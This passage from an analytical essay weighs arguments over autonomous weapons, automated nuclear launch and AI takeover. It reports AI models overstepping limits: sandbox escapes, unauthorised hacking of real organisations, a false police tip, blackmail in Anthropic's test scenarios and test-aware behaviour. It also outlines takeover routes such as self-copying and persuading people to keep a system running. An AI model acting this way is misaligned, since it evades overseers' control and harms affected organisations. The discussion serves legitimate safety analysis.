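Heyns also worried about the standard that robots would meet. A robot built to meet the legal minimum would not commit atrocities, as soldiers sometimes do, but it would also never show more mercy than the law demands, as soldiers sometimes do.

The philosopher Peter Asaro, who helped found a committee that campaigns for robot arms control, distinguished whether a machine can make life-and-death decisions acceptably from whether it should make them at all. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), he argued that a person must review any automated decision to start using lethal force, even if the machine is measurably better than people. He compared this with a court, where defendants have a right to question the rules and how a judge applies them, and to appeal to human understanding, so no level of accuracy would qualify a program to replace the judge.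 Military officers constantly delegate decisions, but they delegate them to people who can bear the responsibility.

The comparison with a court is weaker than it looks, because a soldier under fire never gets to put his case to the person shooting at him. When a robot replaces the rifleman, the soldier loses the chance that someone will see him and decide not to fire. A reliable robot would spare him if he surrendered, but it would be less likely than a rifleman to spare him out of pity when the rules allowed killing him.

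Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two legal scholars who opposed a ban, complained that the argument ends in a moral principle "that one either accepts or does not". Asaro replied that the laws of war already contain the principle, since they call for combatants to weigh lives and show compassion. That gives the principle a basis beyond private intuition, though governments wrote those laws with human soldiers in mind and could write new ones.

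The Catholic Church reaches a similar conclusion. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) quotes Pope Francis's 2024 warning that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. Pope Leo XIV wrote in his first encyclical, in May 2026, that nobody may delegate the decision to use lethal force to "opaque or automated processes". Both popes argued that handing these decisions to algorithms degrades human dignity and shields leaders from the moral weight of their actions. Leo accepts that military AI can help to defend and protect civilians, according to National Catholic Reporter's *AI will make war worse, Pope Leo warns*.

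### Responsibility

Weizenbaum also foresaw the second argument. In *The Limits of Computation*, Berry (2023) quotes his 1972 warning that "no human is any longer responsible" for a machine's output, which leaves people no basis for challenging it.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) argued that using autonomous weapons would be unethical because a just war requires someone who can justly be held responsible for the deaths, and these weapons leave nobody who can be. Suppose such a weapon decides to commit an atrocity for which a court would try a soldier. Trying its designers would be unfair because they built it to make its own choices. Trying the commander who sent it would also be unfair, because the commander could not have predicted what it would do. Trying the machine makes little sense if nobody can punish it.

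Heyns took the problem seriously but listed possible solutions. An army could name the responsible person before each mission, divide responsibility among several people, or record every lethal attack and review the footage afterwards. Existing law holds commanders responsible for subordinates' crimes that they knew about or should have known about, but Heyns left open whether commanders would understand a robot's programming well enough to be criminally liable for what it did. A new law could make a commander liable regardless. Someone would then be held responsible, but Sparrow requires that the person deserve it, and a careful commander whose robot does something unforeseeable may not.

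*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a later paper in the journal that published Sparrow's, denies that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle and argues that the case against them rests on an incoherent assumption. One difficulty is that if the machine truly makes its own decisions, it seems fit to bear some blame, and if it doesn't, it is carrying out the decisions of people, who can bear the blame themselves.

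Unlike the dignity argument, the responsibility argument depends on how intelligent the machine is. Sparrow's 2016 article *Robots and Respect* describes a range from landmines to human beings, in which the question of whether the machine itself is guilty arises only towards the upper end. The responsibility gap therefore opens when a machine is too complex to treat as a tool, and it might close again if machines became enough like people to be full moral agents who answer for themselves.

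### Robots that might obey the law better

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin starts from how badly people behave in war. Soldiers kill out of fear, anger and revenge, and they misread what they see. Sparrow, who disagrees with Arkin, fairly summarizes his case that robots could accept more danger to be sure of a target, use better sensors, combine information from more sources, and act without panic. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each planned attack against the laws of war and block any that broke them. He compares the robots with the soldiers they would replace, so they would not have to be perfect.

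Heyns described a case that favors Arkin's side. A soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is a fighter may shoot at once to protect himself. A robot could move closer and fire only if the stranger fired first. Heyns also reported the argument that states might have a duty to use robots that obeyed the law better than people, just as some human rights groups had argued that armies with precision bombs should use them.

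Critics replied that robots were nowhere near this standard. Sparrow pointed out that a robot would have to tell a rifle from a folded umbrella, and that even a rifle is weak evidence that someone is a combatant in places where men carry weapons as a matter of honour. A tank may be an old one that children climb on in a playground. A warship whose whole crew is busy keeping it afloat is no longer a threat, but it may look much like a working one on radar. He thought that some of these judgements would take human-level intelligence, which in 2016 seemed very distant. A frontier model can now explain why a tank in a playground is not a target, although recognising one through smoke from a moving vehicle is harder. Arkin could accept all of these criticisms and still argue that robots might meet the standard later.

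Speed is another reason to let machines fire. If a ship first detects a missile 20 kilometres away, and the missile travels one kilometre per second, it will arrive in 20 seconds. A sailor who had to approve each shot would mostly add delay. Besides Phalanx, Heyns listed an American land system that automatically destroys incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. These weapons raise little difficulty for the dignity argument because destroying a shell violates nobody's dignity, and Asaro thought that a treaty might exempt some missile defences as borderline cases. But Phalanx can also fire at aircraft, which may have crews. Speed alone would justify much more than missile defence, since dogfights between aircraft can also depend on decisions that pilots must make within seconds.

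### An automatic answer to a nuclear attack

The American nuclear deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin took the argument from speed much further in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019). They feared that hypersonic missiles and hard-to-detect cruise missiles would leave a president too little time to respond, and quoted an estimate of perhaps six minutes from the launch of a hypersonic cruise missile to its impact. They proposed that the president choose responses to various attacks in advance. An AI system would then detect an attack, decide which response fitted it, and direct American forces to carry it out. Unlike the Soviet Perimeter system, it would assess the incoming threat itself.

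They also considered building forces that could better survive a first strike, attacking first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to strike, and placing missiles close enough to rivals to frighten them into arms control. They admitted that AI fails in many ways. They noted that a program can master Go by playing it over and over but cannot learn nuclear war that way.

Five years later, the pair described their system in more detail in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. It has a manual mode, which speeds up warning and reminds the president of the response he preferred in peacetime, and an automatic mode, which orders that response without asking him again. The president could switch to automatic in a crisis and tell the enemy so. Several algorithms of different designs would have to reach the same result from the sensor data, and a person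 would step in if they did not. One of their arguments is hard to dismiss. Presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises, so they would face the decision for the first time in a real attack, and a choice made calmly with advisers may well be better than one made in minutes.

But a president can rehearse a choice without automating it, and the manual mode would preserve most of that benefit. The automatic mode would leave the president no chance to notice that events fit none of the scenarios he studied. Using different algorithms also offers little protection if they all receive the same bad data, as they would have in 1979, when simulated missiles appeared on NORAD's screens. Lowther and McGiffin would keep the existing check between infrared satellites and radar, which protects much better against such faults. The case for removing the president altogether depends on the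 claim that retaliation must come within minutes, which missile submarines make doubtful. A reply in War on the Rocks called their idea "a recipe for disaster" and criticized it as too optimistic about automated systems.

The two men oppose using general AI in such a system and say it could never turn into Skynet because its tools would be narrow. That addresses the fear that the machine would rebel, but not the fear that it would make a mistake. The proposal would also give the system as much authority as any machine could have.

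Reliability may not make an automatic launch system safer for everyone else. In an experiment described in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) asked British members of parliament and the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on countries that came to Estonia's aid. When Russia had automated the threat, respondents found it more credible and were more willing to back down. An aggressor could want a machine because it would reliably carry out a suicidal threat that a person might refuse to carry out.

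Human control has weaknesses too. In *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 ChinaTalk interview, the former American official Chris McGuire wanted AI throughout the warning system but insisted that "pressing the button must stay with the president". The host, Jordan Schneider, was not sure how much that reassured him, since a stressed president might have five minutes to choose a war plan.

### Half as many wrongful killings

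Suppose that in every 1,000 engagements, trained soldiers wrongfully kill 20 people, such as civilians or fighters who have surrendered. A robot sent on the same missions would wrongfully kill 10 and achieve just as much. Should an army send the robot?

Someone who thinks authority should follow performance will say the robot should be trusted to kill, because 10 more people will live. The robot halves the deaths per engagement from 20 to 10, but a government that risks no soldiers may fight more often. If it fights twice as often, the robot saves no lives overall, and if it fights three times as often, deaths rise from 20 to 30. Heyns warned more generally that fewer casualties in each conflict could still mean more casualties overall.

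The figure of 10 is also harder to establish than the error rate of a ship's gun. Armies dispute who counted as a civilian, and they often investigate their own killings. The robot's record in the last war may also be a poor guide to the next one. An enemy who learns what the robot looks for can disguise fighters or make civilians resemble them. Every robot may also run the same software, so a single flaw could appear across the whole army at once.

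Then there is the question of why the robot needs the trigger at all. Asaro argued that software good enough to outperform soldiers could advise them instead. Suppose that each engagement involves one person whom the soldier might wrongly shoot, and that nobody can fire unless both the soldier and the machine judge the target lawful. The soldier is wrong 2% of the time and the machine 1%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same person once in 5,000 engagements:

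0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002

That is 0.2 wrongful killings per 1,000 engagements, compared with 10 for the robot alone. If the soldier agrees with the machine every time, the figure is 10 again, so adding the soldier never raises the rate of wrongful killings. But the pair will miss more real enemies and act more slowly, and a soldier whose weapon won't fire may die. The arrangement is also stricter than the advice Asaro had in mind, which a frightened soldier could ignore. The machine can stop a shot but not take one, much like Arkin's ethical governor applied to a human.

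In many situations, then, an army could keep a person involved in the decision without accepting more wrongful deaths. The difficult cases are those where it can't, such as when an underwater drone must stay out of contact to avoid detection or an enemy has jammed the link to an aircraft. If the army has to fight in such a case, it must choose between 10 wrongful deaths and 20.

Defenders of the dignity argument have to explain why the other 10 should die so that a person can make the decision. They could say that being killed by someone who might have refused is a different wrong from being processed by a machine. But civilians in the area would probably prefer the robot, and it seems strange to defend their dignity by doubling their risk of being wrongly killed. The argument is more convincing for enemy fighters. They gain nothing from the fall in wrongful killings, because killing them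 is lawful, and they lose the chance that a person would spare them.

The responsibility argument has a similar problem. When soldiers kill wrongfully, a court can at least try them, and the threat of trial may prevent some later killings. Engineers who study a robot's recordings and correct its software might prevent more. Blame also matters for other reasons, including what it means to the victims' families, but it is hard to argue that blame matters more than 10 lives.

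If a second, much better robot wrongfully killed one-hundredth as many people as soldiers do, some of those who refused the first robot would probably accept this one. Their objection was serious, but a large enough reduction in wrongful deaths could outweigh it. Heyns's wording doesn't allow for that, so anyone who agrees with him has to refuse the second robot as well.

### Shells and landmines

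Weapons that armies already use also pose a problem for the dignity argument. A gunner may fire at a map reference and kill people he never sees, and a mine kills whoever steps on it, perhaps years after the soldiers who laid it have left. Neither way of killing shows the victims any respect. If both are acceptable, it is hard to see why killing by a robot that at least observes people before it shoots should be worse.

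In his 2016 article, Sparrow tried to explain what is different about robots. He conceded that the case against them as evil in themselves was weaker than some critics had claimed, but thought it strong enough to support a ban. His argument depended on whether a weapon conveys respect for the enemy. A reply with the same main title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that the distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory and cannot support a moral difference.

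Landmines are the easier case for Sparrow's side, which can condemn them. Heyns counted the lack of a human decision among the reasons countries had banned them, although most of the largest military powers have never joined that ban. Shells are a harder case, because the argument for allowing them could also allow some robots. A defender can say that a gunner chooses a particular target at a particular time, and so meets Asaro's test, which requires a considered human decision in each use of force. But a commander who sends a robot to attack the fighters in a particular street for the next ten minutes has made a decision about as specific as the gunner's.

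A robot still differs from a shell in that it picks out its victims from among the people nearby without a person making that choice, whereas nobody and nothing selects the victims when a shell lands. This explains why the robot disturbs people more. But the better a weapon becomes at telling one person from another, the more choosing it does, so the objection applies most strongly to the weapons that could spare the most civilians. A supporter of a ban can accept this, or can extend the objection to much of modern artillery. The objection is a weak reason to prefer an indiscriminate barrage to a robot that can tell people apart when those are the only two options.

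### Objections that expire

Campaigners for a ban often combine objections that better technology would remove with objections that would remain. In a November 2026 statement, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots warned of indiscriminate attacks and algorithmic bias, as well as lost accountability and damage to human dignity. That month the International Committee of the Red Cross called autonomous weapons "unpredictable" and also urged states never to hand life-and-death decisions to machines, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. Pope Leo's phrase "opaque or automated" also combines the two kinds of objection, since engineers might make a process less opaque without making it less automated.

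| Objection | Would greater reliability answer it? | What else might answer it |
|---|---|---|
| It mistakes civilians for fighters | Yes | A person who checks the target |
| It is biased against some groups | Yes, if tests cover those groups | Better training data |
| Nobody can predict or explain its choices | Partly | Shorter and simpler missions |
| Nobody can justly take the blame | No | New rules on liability, or a machine that is a moral agent |
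| It makes war easier to start | No, and it might make this worse | Political limits on going to war |
| A machine chooses who dies | No | Nothing about the machine |

Critics have good reasons to use objections that would no longer hold if the machines improved. These objections apply to weapons that armies might buy this year, and the laws of war already forbid a weapon that cannot tell civilians from fighters. They also persuade people who have no view about dignity. Anthropic relied on one of them in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, when it argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

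A campaign that talks mainly about errors could end with governments buying more accurate robots. Weizenbaum told a story about a similar outcome, summarised in a lecture from the University of St Andrews. Scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam thought moral opposition was not enough, so they proposed a practical alternative, the large-scale use of landmines. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons Put Human Dignity First* recommends in its title that dignity come first, and it lists arms races, escalation, broken chains of command and failures that spread at machine speed among the reasons people give for a ban.

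How far the weapons question is separate from the question of intelligence also depends on the objection to autonomous weapons. If the only objection is that they make mistakes, progress in AI could eventually justify allowing them. The responsibility argument still applies to more accurate weapons, but it depends on what sort of mind the machine has. Only the claim that no machine may choose to kill a person applies equally to a landmine, a present-day drone and a superintelligence. Anyone who wants to keep the two questions fully independent has to accept that claim, even when a robot makes one-hundredth of the mistakes a human would.

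Nuclear launch is a partial exception. Proof that a machine is reliable could in principle answer an objection based on reliability there too, but that proof would require a record of real attacks and false alarms that nobody can collect. Someone who would trust a proven robot with a rifle can therefore refuse to trust any machine with a launch order, without having to believe that killing by machine violates human dignity.

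## The view that a capable enough system would get access anyway

A government that refuses to let any machine launch a nuclear weapon still assumes the machine will stay within the limits people set. Many people who worry about superintelligence doubt that. They think a system with no authority could still be dangerous if it were good enough at getting access, so rules about authority would leave most of the danger in place.

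The argument began with *The Basic AI Drives*, in which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) wrote that a chess robot would be dangerous unless its designers took great care. A robot that always picks the action leading to the most good chess has a reason to stop people switching it off, because it can't play while it is off. Omohundro (2016) reported in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that his nine-year-old nephew could follow this and explain it to friends, while some adults at his lectures stood up, red in the face, to dispute it.

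According to *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the chess-playing robot would also benefit from more computing power, and from money to buy chess books and hire tutors. If it spread copies of itself over many places, losing any one copy would matter less. Nobody has to program these aims into the robot, because they follow from the goal of playing chess and the ability to plan.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) extended the argument to almost any goal. His orthogonality thesis is that, with some caveats, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so people cannot count on a very intelligent machine having decent aims. His instrumental convergence thesis is that agents that are intelligent enough will pursue similar intermediate goals even if their final goals are very different. A machine built to prove theorems and one built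 to sell shoes could both benefit from money, computers and freedom from interference. If Bostrom is right, people could predict roughly what a superintelligence would try to get without knowing its final goal.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that building a superintelligence would kill everyone. They expect it to have goals that nobody chose, because companies train AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece. They compare a conflict with it to a game against a top chess program, in which a human player can't predict which moves will beat him but can be confident that he will lose.

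The last step is that every barrier between such a system and what it could use depends on software, which has mistakes in it, or on people, who can be careless, gullible or open to bribes. A system capable enough to find these weaknesses better than people do will tend to gain access even if nobody grants it any authority.

On this view, weapons are only one of many means a superintelligence could use. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it could spread copies of itself online, talk people into leaving it running, or gain bargaining power by breaking into critical systems. The paper also quotes the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it could offer itself to foreign governments with little to lose, promising to help them dominate the world. A government that accepted would be giving it authority willingly.

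A hostile superintelligence might have little use for missiles, at least at first, because a nuclear war would destroy power stations and chip factories that it needed. It could therefore have a good reason to avoid the war that a faulty warning computer might start by accident. Withholding the launch codes would help prevent such an accident but would do little to protect against a superintelligence.

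### Whether such goals would arise

No real chess program, however strong, has tried to stop anyone from closing it, because such programs search only through chess moves. Omohundro's robot differs because it can represent its own shutdown and consider actions in the wider world. The relevant ability is planning in the real world, which chess programs lack and the AI agents of 2026 increasingly have.

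Even for a system that can plan, the usefulness of money and power is not enough to establish Bostrom's second thesis. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that the thesis also requires an account of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. On one account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more probable. Suppose an AI assistant has a 99% chance of booking a restaurant table, and taking over the telephone network would raise this to 99.9%. The takeover promotes the goal in that sense, but it would be a foolish plan if it carried a 5% chance that somebody would switch the assistant off before it made the booking.

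The danger therefore seems greatest with goals that have no natural end, such as proving as many theorems as possible, and with systems that could seize resources at little risk to themselves. A defender of Bostrom can reply that seizing resources becomes less risky for a system as it becomes more capable. The same assistant might take over the telephone network if it were sure of getting away with it, unless its goals also included leaving other people's networks alone.

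Human beings are an awkward case for the theory too. *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2018) tests it in four ways, including against the messiness of human motives. People are the most intelligent agents we know of, and most of them don't have a single final goal or try to take over the world, though a few do try, and a few are enough to pose a threat. The paper also considers moral realism, the view that there are moral facts. If there are, a superintelligence might discover them and behave well. Rendall and colleagues reply that a machine might recognise moral truths without acting on them.

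The way companies train AI gives a more practical reason for concern. Rendall and colleagues explain that training rewards a system for what it does, but developers remain largely ignorant of why it does it. Many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training and then different behaviour elsewhere. Experts disagree about how often this will end badly. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also quote Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence that year and found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

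Laboratory tests have since produced behaviour that looks like what Omohundro predicted. Anthropic describes scenarios in which models acted on their own motives against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or steering a human coworker. In its earlier scenarios, models attempted blackmail. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company later traced the blackmail to online text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. Anthropic says newer models no longer behave this way.

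If that explanation is right, the models were imitating stories about machines like Omohundro's robot rather than working out that survival would serve their goals. The tests are then weaker evidence for his theory than they first appear. The success of the fix also suggests that developers can train such tendencies out of present models, but a far more capable planner might still reach the same behaviour by reasoning.

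### Whether capability becomes power

Narayanan and Kapoor most doubt the step from capability to power, and they favor keeping capable systems from gaining power. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, an account of a May 2025 debate between Kapoor and the forecaster Eli Lifland, identifies this step as the central disagreement. One side treats more capable models as more powerful almost by definition, while the other thinks institutions, incentives and regulation determine how much power a model has.

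Human politics gives reason to doubt that a capable enough system would get access anyway. Presidents and generals are seldom the cleverest people in their countries. They are powerful because they hold offices that other people respect, and intelligence alone doesn't get a brilliant physicist out of prison. But presidents also employ physicists, and countries that couldn't make use of clever people have often lost wars to countries that could. Intelligence seems to need money, tools and cooperation to become power, but it also helps in getting all three.

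Those who expect an AI takeover often compare people with gorillas, which are stronger than people yet depend on them for survival. But people came to dominate gorillas over thousands of years by building up numbers, tools and shared knowledge, not through the intelligence of any one person. A single AI system in a data centre has no such history, although it could use human tools and knowledge from the start and copy itself much faster than people can raise children.

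Some obstacles may also be physical. James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues discuss, argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures that could protect nuclear forces from attempts to find and destroy them. He also asks how anyone can constructively define something that, by hypothesis, people cannot conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, which is true but doesn't show that the threat is probable.

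An invented example shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a system keeps trying to get past a barrier. On each attempt it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that somebody notices and shuts it down. People will nearly always catch it first, and its chance of ever getting through is about 1%:

0.0001 ÷ (0.0001 + 0.01) ≈ 0.01

Now suppose a more capable system is ten times as likely to get through on each attempt and only a tenth as likely to attract notice. Its chance of getting through rises to 50%:

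0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.001) = 0.5

Each tenfold change looks modest alone, but together they turn a barrier that nearly always holds into one that fails about half the time. This is roughly what people who fear superintelligence expect. Sceptics can say that the example leaves out defenders, who will use AI to find and close the same gaps. If defenders made each attempt ten times harder and ten times easier to notice, the chance of the system getting access would go back to 1%.

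The example also assumes that some route to the weapon exists. If a computer has no connection to a missile, the chance of launching the missile from that computer alone is zero, and multiplying that chance by ten still gives zero. A capable system would have to find another route, perhaps through a person.

### What models did in 2026

Several reports from 2026 describe barriers that failed in practice. In July, Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) that some of Anthropic's strongest models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

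Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such incidents. After finding the fourth, the company searched about 481 million records of its models' activity. A first pass picked out 9.2 million for closer review, and the search found nothing else as severe. Most of the records showed no sign of internet access, so four cases in 481 million is not a rate of misbehaviour. The first three incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. According to Anthropic, all three models had been through their safety training but ran without the usual filters and monitoring against misuse.

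The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it was supposed to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and had switched off the safeguards that accompany Anthropic's general releases. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

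Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes milder actions. During tests and the company's own use, Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached restricted data, and got around limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world effects.

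In one incident, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a tip about a homicide and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models, and filling in a web form takes little skill, so the false tip supports worries about access more than worries about superintelligence. The White House responded by requiring AI companies to notify affected parties of such incidents, and Anthropic restricted some kinds of internet access during testing.

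In November the company published results for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It had given its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to contain a program's actions. The models could complete most of the tasks only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of tasks in which each model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox. Later that month the company released a second test, Siren, which used routine tasks, also in a weakened sandbox. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports the results.

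| Model | Used outside files or credentials, first test | Misused outside resources, Siren |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 12.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | Between 0.6% and 1.6% |

Researchers measured these rates in tempting situations they had built, without the protections of released products, so the rates don't measure how often a model misbehaves in everyday use. How the rates changed between models is more informative. Mythos 5.2 crossed the sandbox boundary far less often than Mythos 5.1, even though it is a much better hacker. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found that it roughly doubled its predecessor's results in searches for security flaws. Over these three models, at least, better hacking did not bring more unauthorised hacking, so a developer can improve a model's behaviour while its capabilities grow.

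It is unclear how far to trust the improvement. The new models said they suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and according to Help Net Security, Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model might behave well because it has guessed what the test is for. But Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was measuring changed its results a great deal. Low rates in a test may therefore understate or overstate how often a model misbehaves in real use, depending on what the model thinks the testers are looking for.

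The jump in hacking ability is easier to establish. Anthropic tested its models on 1,829 security flaws that other people had already found and published. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them, and Claude Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3%. An unnamed security firm said that one in six of the confirmed flaws Mythos found had been missed by every other leading model the firm tried. Anthropic offers the full model mainly to organisations it has vetted, and other customers get a version that blocks the riskiest requests. The same skill also helps defenders. Mozilla's engineers had worked with successive Claude models all year, and after each round the remaining flaws were fewer and subtler.

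The models in these accounts reached websites and other organisations' computers, several of them through connections that people had left open by mistake or switched on for a test. They were mostly trying to finish a task. None came close to reaching a weapon, and none gathered resources for a plan of its own.

The reports do support the claim that barriers fail. The people who left the connection open were people whose job was to test dangerous capabilities. One of the four hacking incidents happened in January 2026, but the company's first search missed it and nobody noticed it until August. According to Exame, Anthropic tells customers that a model's good behaviour is not a security control and that they should limit the network connections a model can use. In effect, a company that builds some of the most capable models recommends the remedy favoured by people who think the danger lies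 in access.

### Old computers and isolated missiles

Nuclear forces are unusually hard to break into, partly because so much of their equipment is old. Until 2019, a computer system that helped coordinate American nuclear forces stored data on eight-inch floppy disks. It had no internet connection, so a hacker could not log in to it over the internet. A launch also requires two people to act, under the two-person rule. A hacking exercise against a company's network is therefore very weak evidence of whether a model could get past these barriers.

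Isolation can fail, however. Stuxnet, a malicious program that researchers discovered in 2010, damaged equipment at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant whose control computers were not on the internet. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which had years to prepare and could draw on spies as well as programmers. The case shows that isolation makes an attack slow and expensive, but that a determined attacker with enough resources can overcome it. Whether a superintelligence would be such an attacker depends on how much it could get people to do for it. As governments replace the old equipment with modern networks, some of the protection that came from its age will disappear unless engineers build it into the new systems.

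Isolating launch equipment also doesn't protect the people who give the orders from false information, as the false alarm of November 1979 showed. A system that could corrupt warning data or forge intelligence reports might bring leaders close to ordering an attack. Rendall and colleagues note that AI in an adversary's hands could threaten command and control in new ways. But officers caught the 1979 error by checking other sources, so a deceiver would have to falsify several independent sources at once.

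Isolating nuclear systems is therefore a real obstacle for the models of 2026. It also protects against people who misuse a model, which is a more immediate threat than a model acting alone. Nobody knows how much isolation would help against a superintelligence, and it would not block the other means of gaining power that Rendall and colleagues list.

### Authority that follows capability

Even someone who doubts all the stories about AI escaping can expect the two worries to grow together, because people give more authority to systems that work well. Stix and colleagues include this in their definition of a "state of vulnerability", which society enters when a highly advanced AI system has, or could get for itself, enough capability, resources and permission to cause a loss of control once something triggers it.

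A system could get access in two ways. In the first, people put it in a critical role with wide permissions, perhaps because they misjudge it or feel pressure to match a competitor's speed. In the second, the system gets around its limits and obtains access people did not mean to give it. The definition covers both, so a system is equally able to do harm whether people gave it access or it took it.

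The trigger could be misalignment, meaning that the system's goals differ from what people intended, or a malfunction. Stix and colleagues illustrate malfunction with an old fault in the GPT-2 and GPT-3 language models. When users asked about a certain nonsense word, the model explained the word "distribute" instead. That was harmless in a chatbot, but nobody had predicted it, and a similar surprise in a system that ran an electricity grid could do serious damage. Malfunctions matter for weapons because they can happen even in a system whose goals match what people intended.

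Stix and colleagues go further and argue that most paths from a state of vulnerability eventually lead to a loss of control, since nobody can guarantee that a system will never fail. This holds if the risk stays roughly constant. A 1% chance of disaster every year adds up to about 63% over a century. But if engineers halved the risk every year, starting from 1%, the total would never exceed 2%, even though every year would carry some risk. The lack of a guarantee therefore doesn't by itself make disaster likely. Much depends on whether safety improves faster than people extend the system's role, and Stix and colleagues also think that layers of testing, monitoring and emergency planning might hold off a loss of control.

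*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, describes how people could lose control gradually, without an AI escaping or a sudden accident. Economies, cultures and states serve people's interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Those people can strike, protest or refuse an order. As AI does more of the work, institutions can ignore them more easily. Each replacement may make sense on its own because the machine is cheaper or better, but the changes can reinforce one another. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from automated industry has less reason to listen to voters who want to slow automation down.

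A ruler who wants to fire on a crowd needs soldiers who will do it, and soldiers have sometimes refused. Replacing them with machines that obey every order would remove one of the oldest limits on a ruler's power, without any rebellion or malfunction. How much of that limit disappears depends on the machines' capability, because a ruler can do without soldiers only when machines can do their jobs.

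The argument is weaker for nuclear weapons because leaders give up other people's jobs more readily than their own. A president who gladly automates the analysis of satellite pictures still has an obvious interest in keeping the final decision. Voters and legislatures can also slow the handover to AI if they notice it in time. In the 2025 debate, Kapoor expected people to keep an important job checking what AI systems do, while Lifland thought AI would soon take over the checking too. If Lifland is right, leaders might keep their formal authority but depend entirely on machines for information about what was happening.

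Competition between countries makes such access more likely. Rendall and colleagues expect a race for advanced AI to leave governments less time for decisions in a crisis and encourage them to automate more of those decisions. They think automated launch might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind. They also expect governments to demand AI that serves the national interest, and governments that do not pursue power to lose influence to those that do. An AI system might then seek power because its government built it to, and Omohundro's account of how such goals arise by accident would hardly matter.

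If the intermediate view is right, the two risks are distinct in concept but rise together. The link is loose, because fear as well as skill can lead people to give a machine more authority, as happened with Perimetr, and people use landmines even though they have no intelligence. But frontier models are gaining skills that would be useful in nearly every part of a defence ministry. A ministry could deny such a model any role in the launch order and still depend on it for almost everything else, including writing intelligence summaries, guarding networks and planning the movement of forces.

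## Whether human approval keeps the decision human

People who think the danger lies in giving AI authority usually propose keeping a person in charge of any decision to attack. That works only if the person can tell the AI's good recommendations from its bad ones. If an officer approves every recommendation, the same attacks go ahead as would without him, even though he has the right to refuse.

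### The right to decide and control over the decision

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole analysed this problem in companies in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). In their model, a boss has the right to choose among several projects, some of them disastrous, and a subordinate can investigate the projects and propose one. If the boss has investigated them herself, she picks the one she likes best. If she hasn't, accepting the proposal is better than picking blindly, as long as she and the subordinate usually want the same thing. She has formal authority either way, but when she accepts the proposal without examining it, the subordinate has real authority because his information determines the choice.

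If E is the chance that the boss becomes informed and e is the chance that the subordinate does, the subordinate has real authority with this probability:

(1 − E) × e

Suppose a warning system always produces an assessment, so e is 1. A president with several days to question his advisers might reach an independent view 80% of the time, and the system's assessment would decide the other 20% of cases. With five minutes, he might reach an independent view only 5% of the time, and the system's share would rise to 95% without any change in the law. Aghion and Tirole list urgency and overload among the conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, and a nuclear warning involves both.

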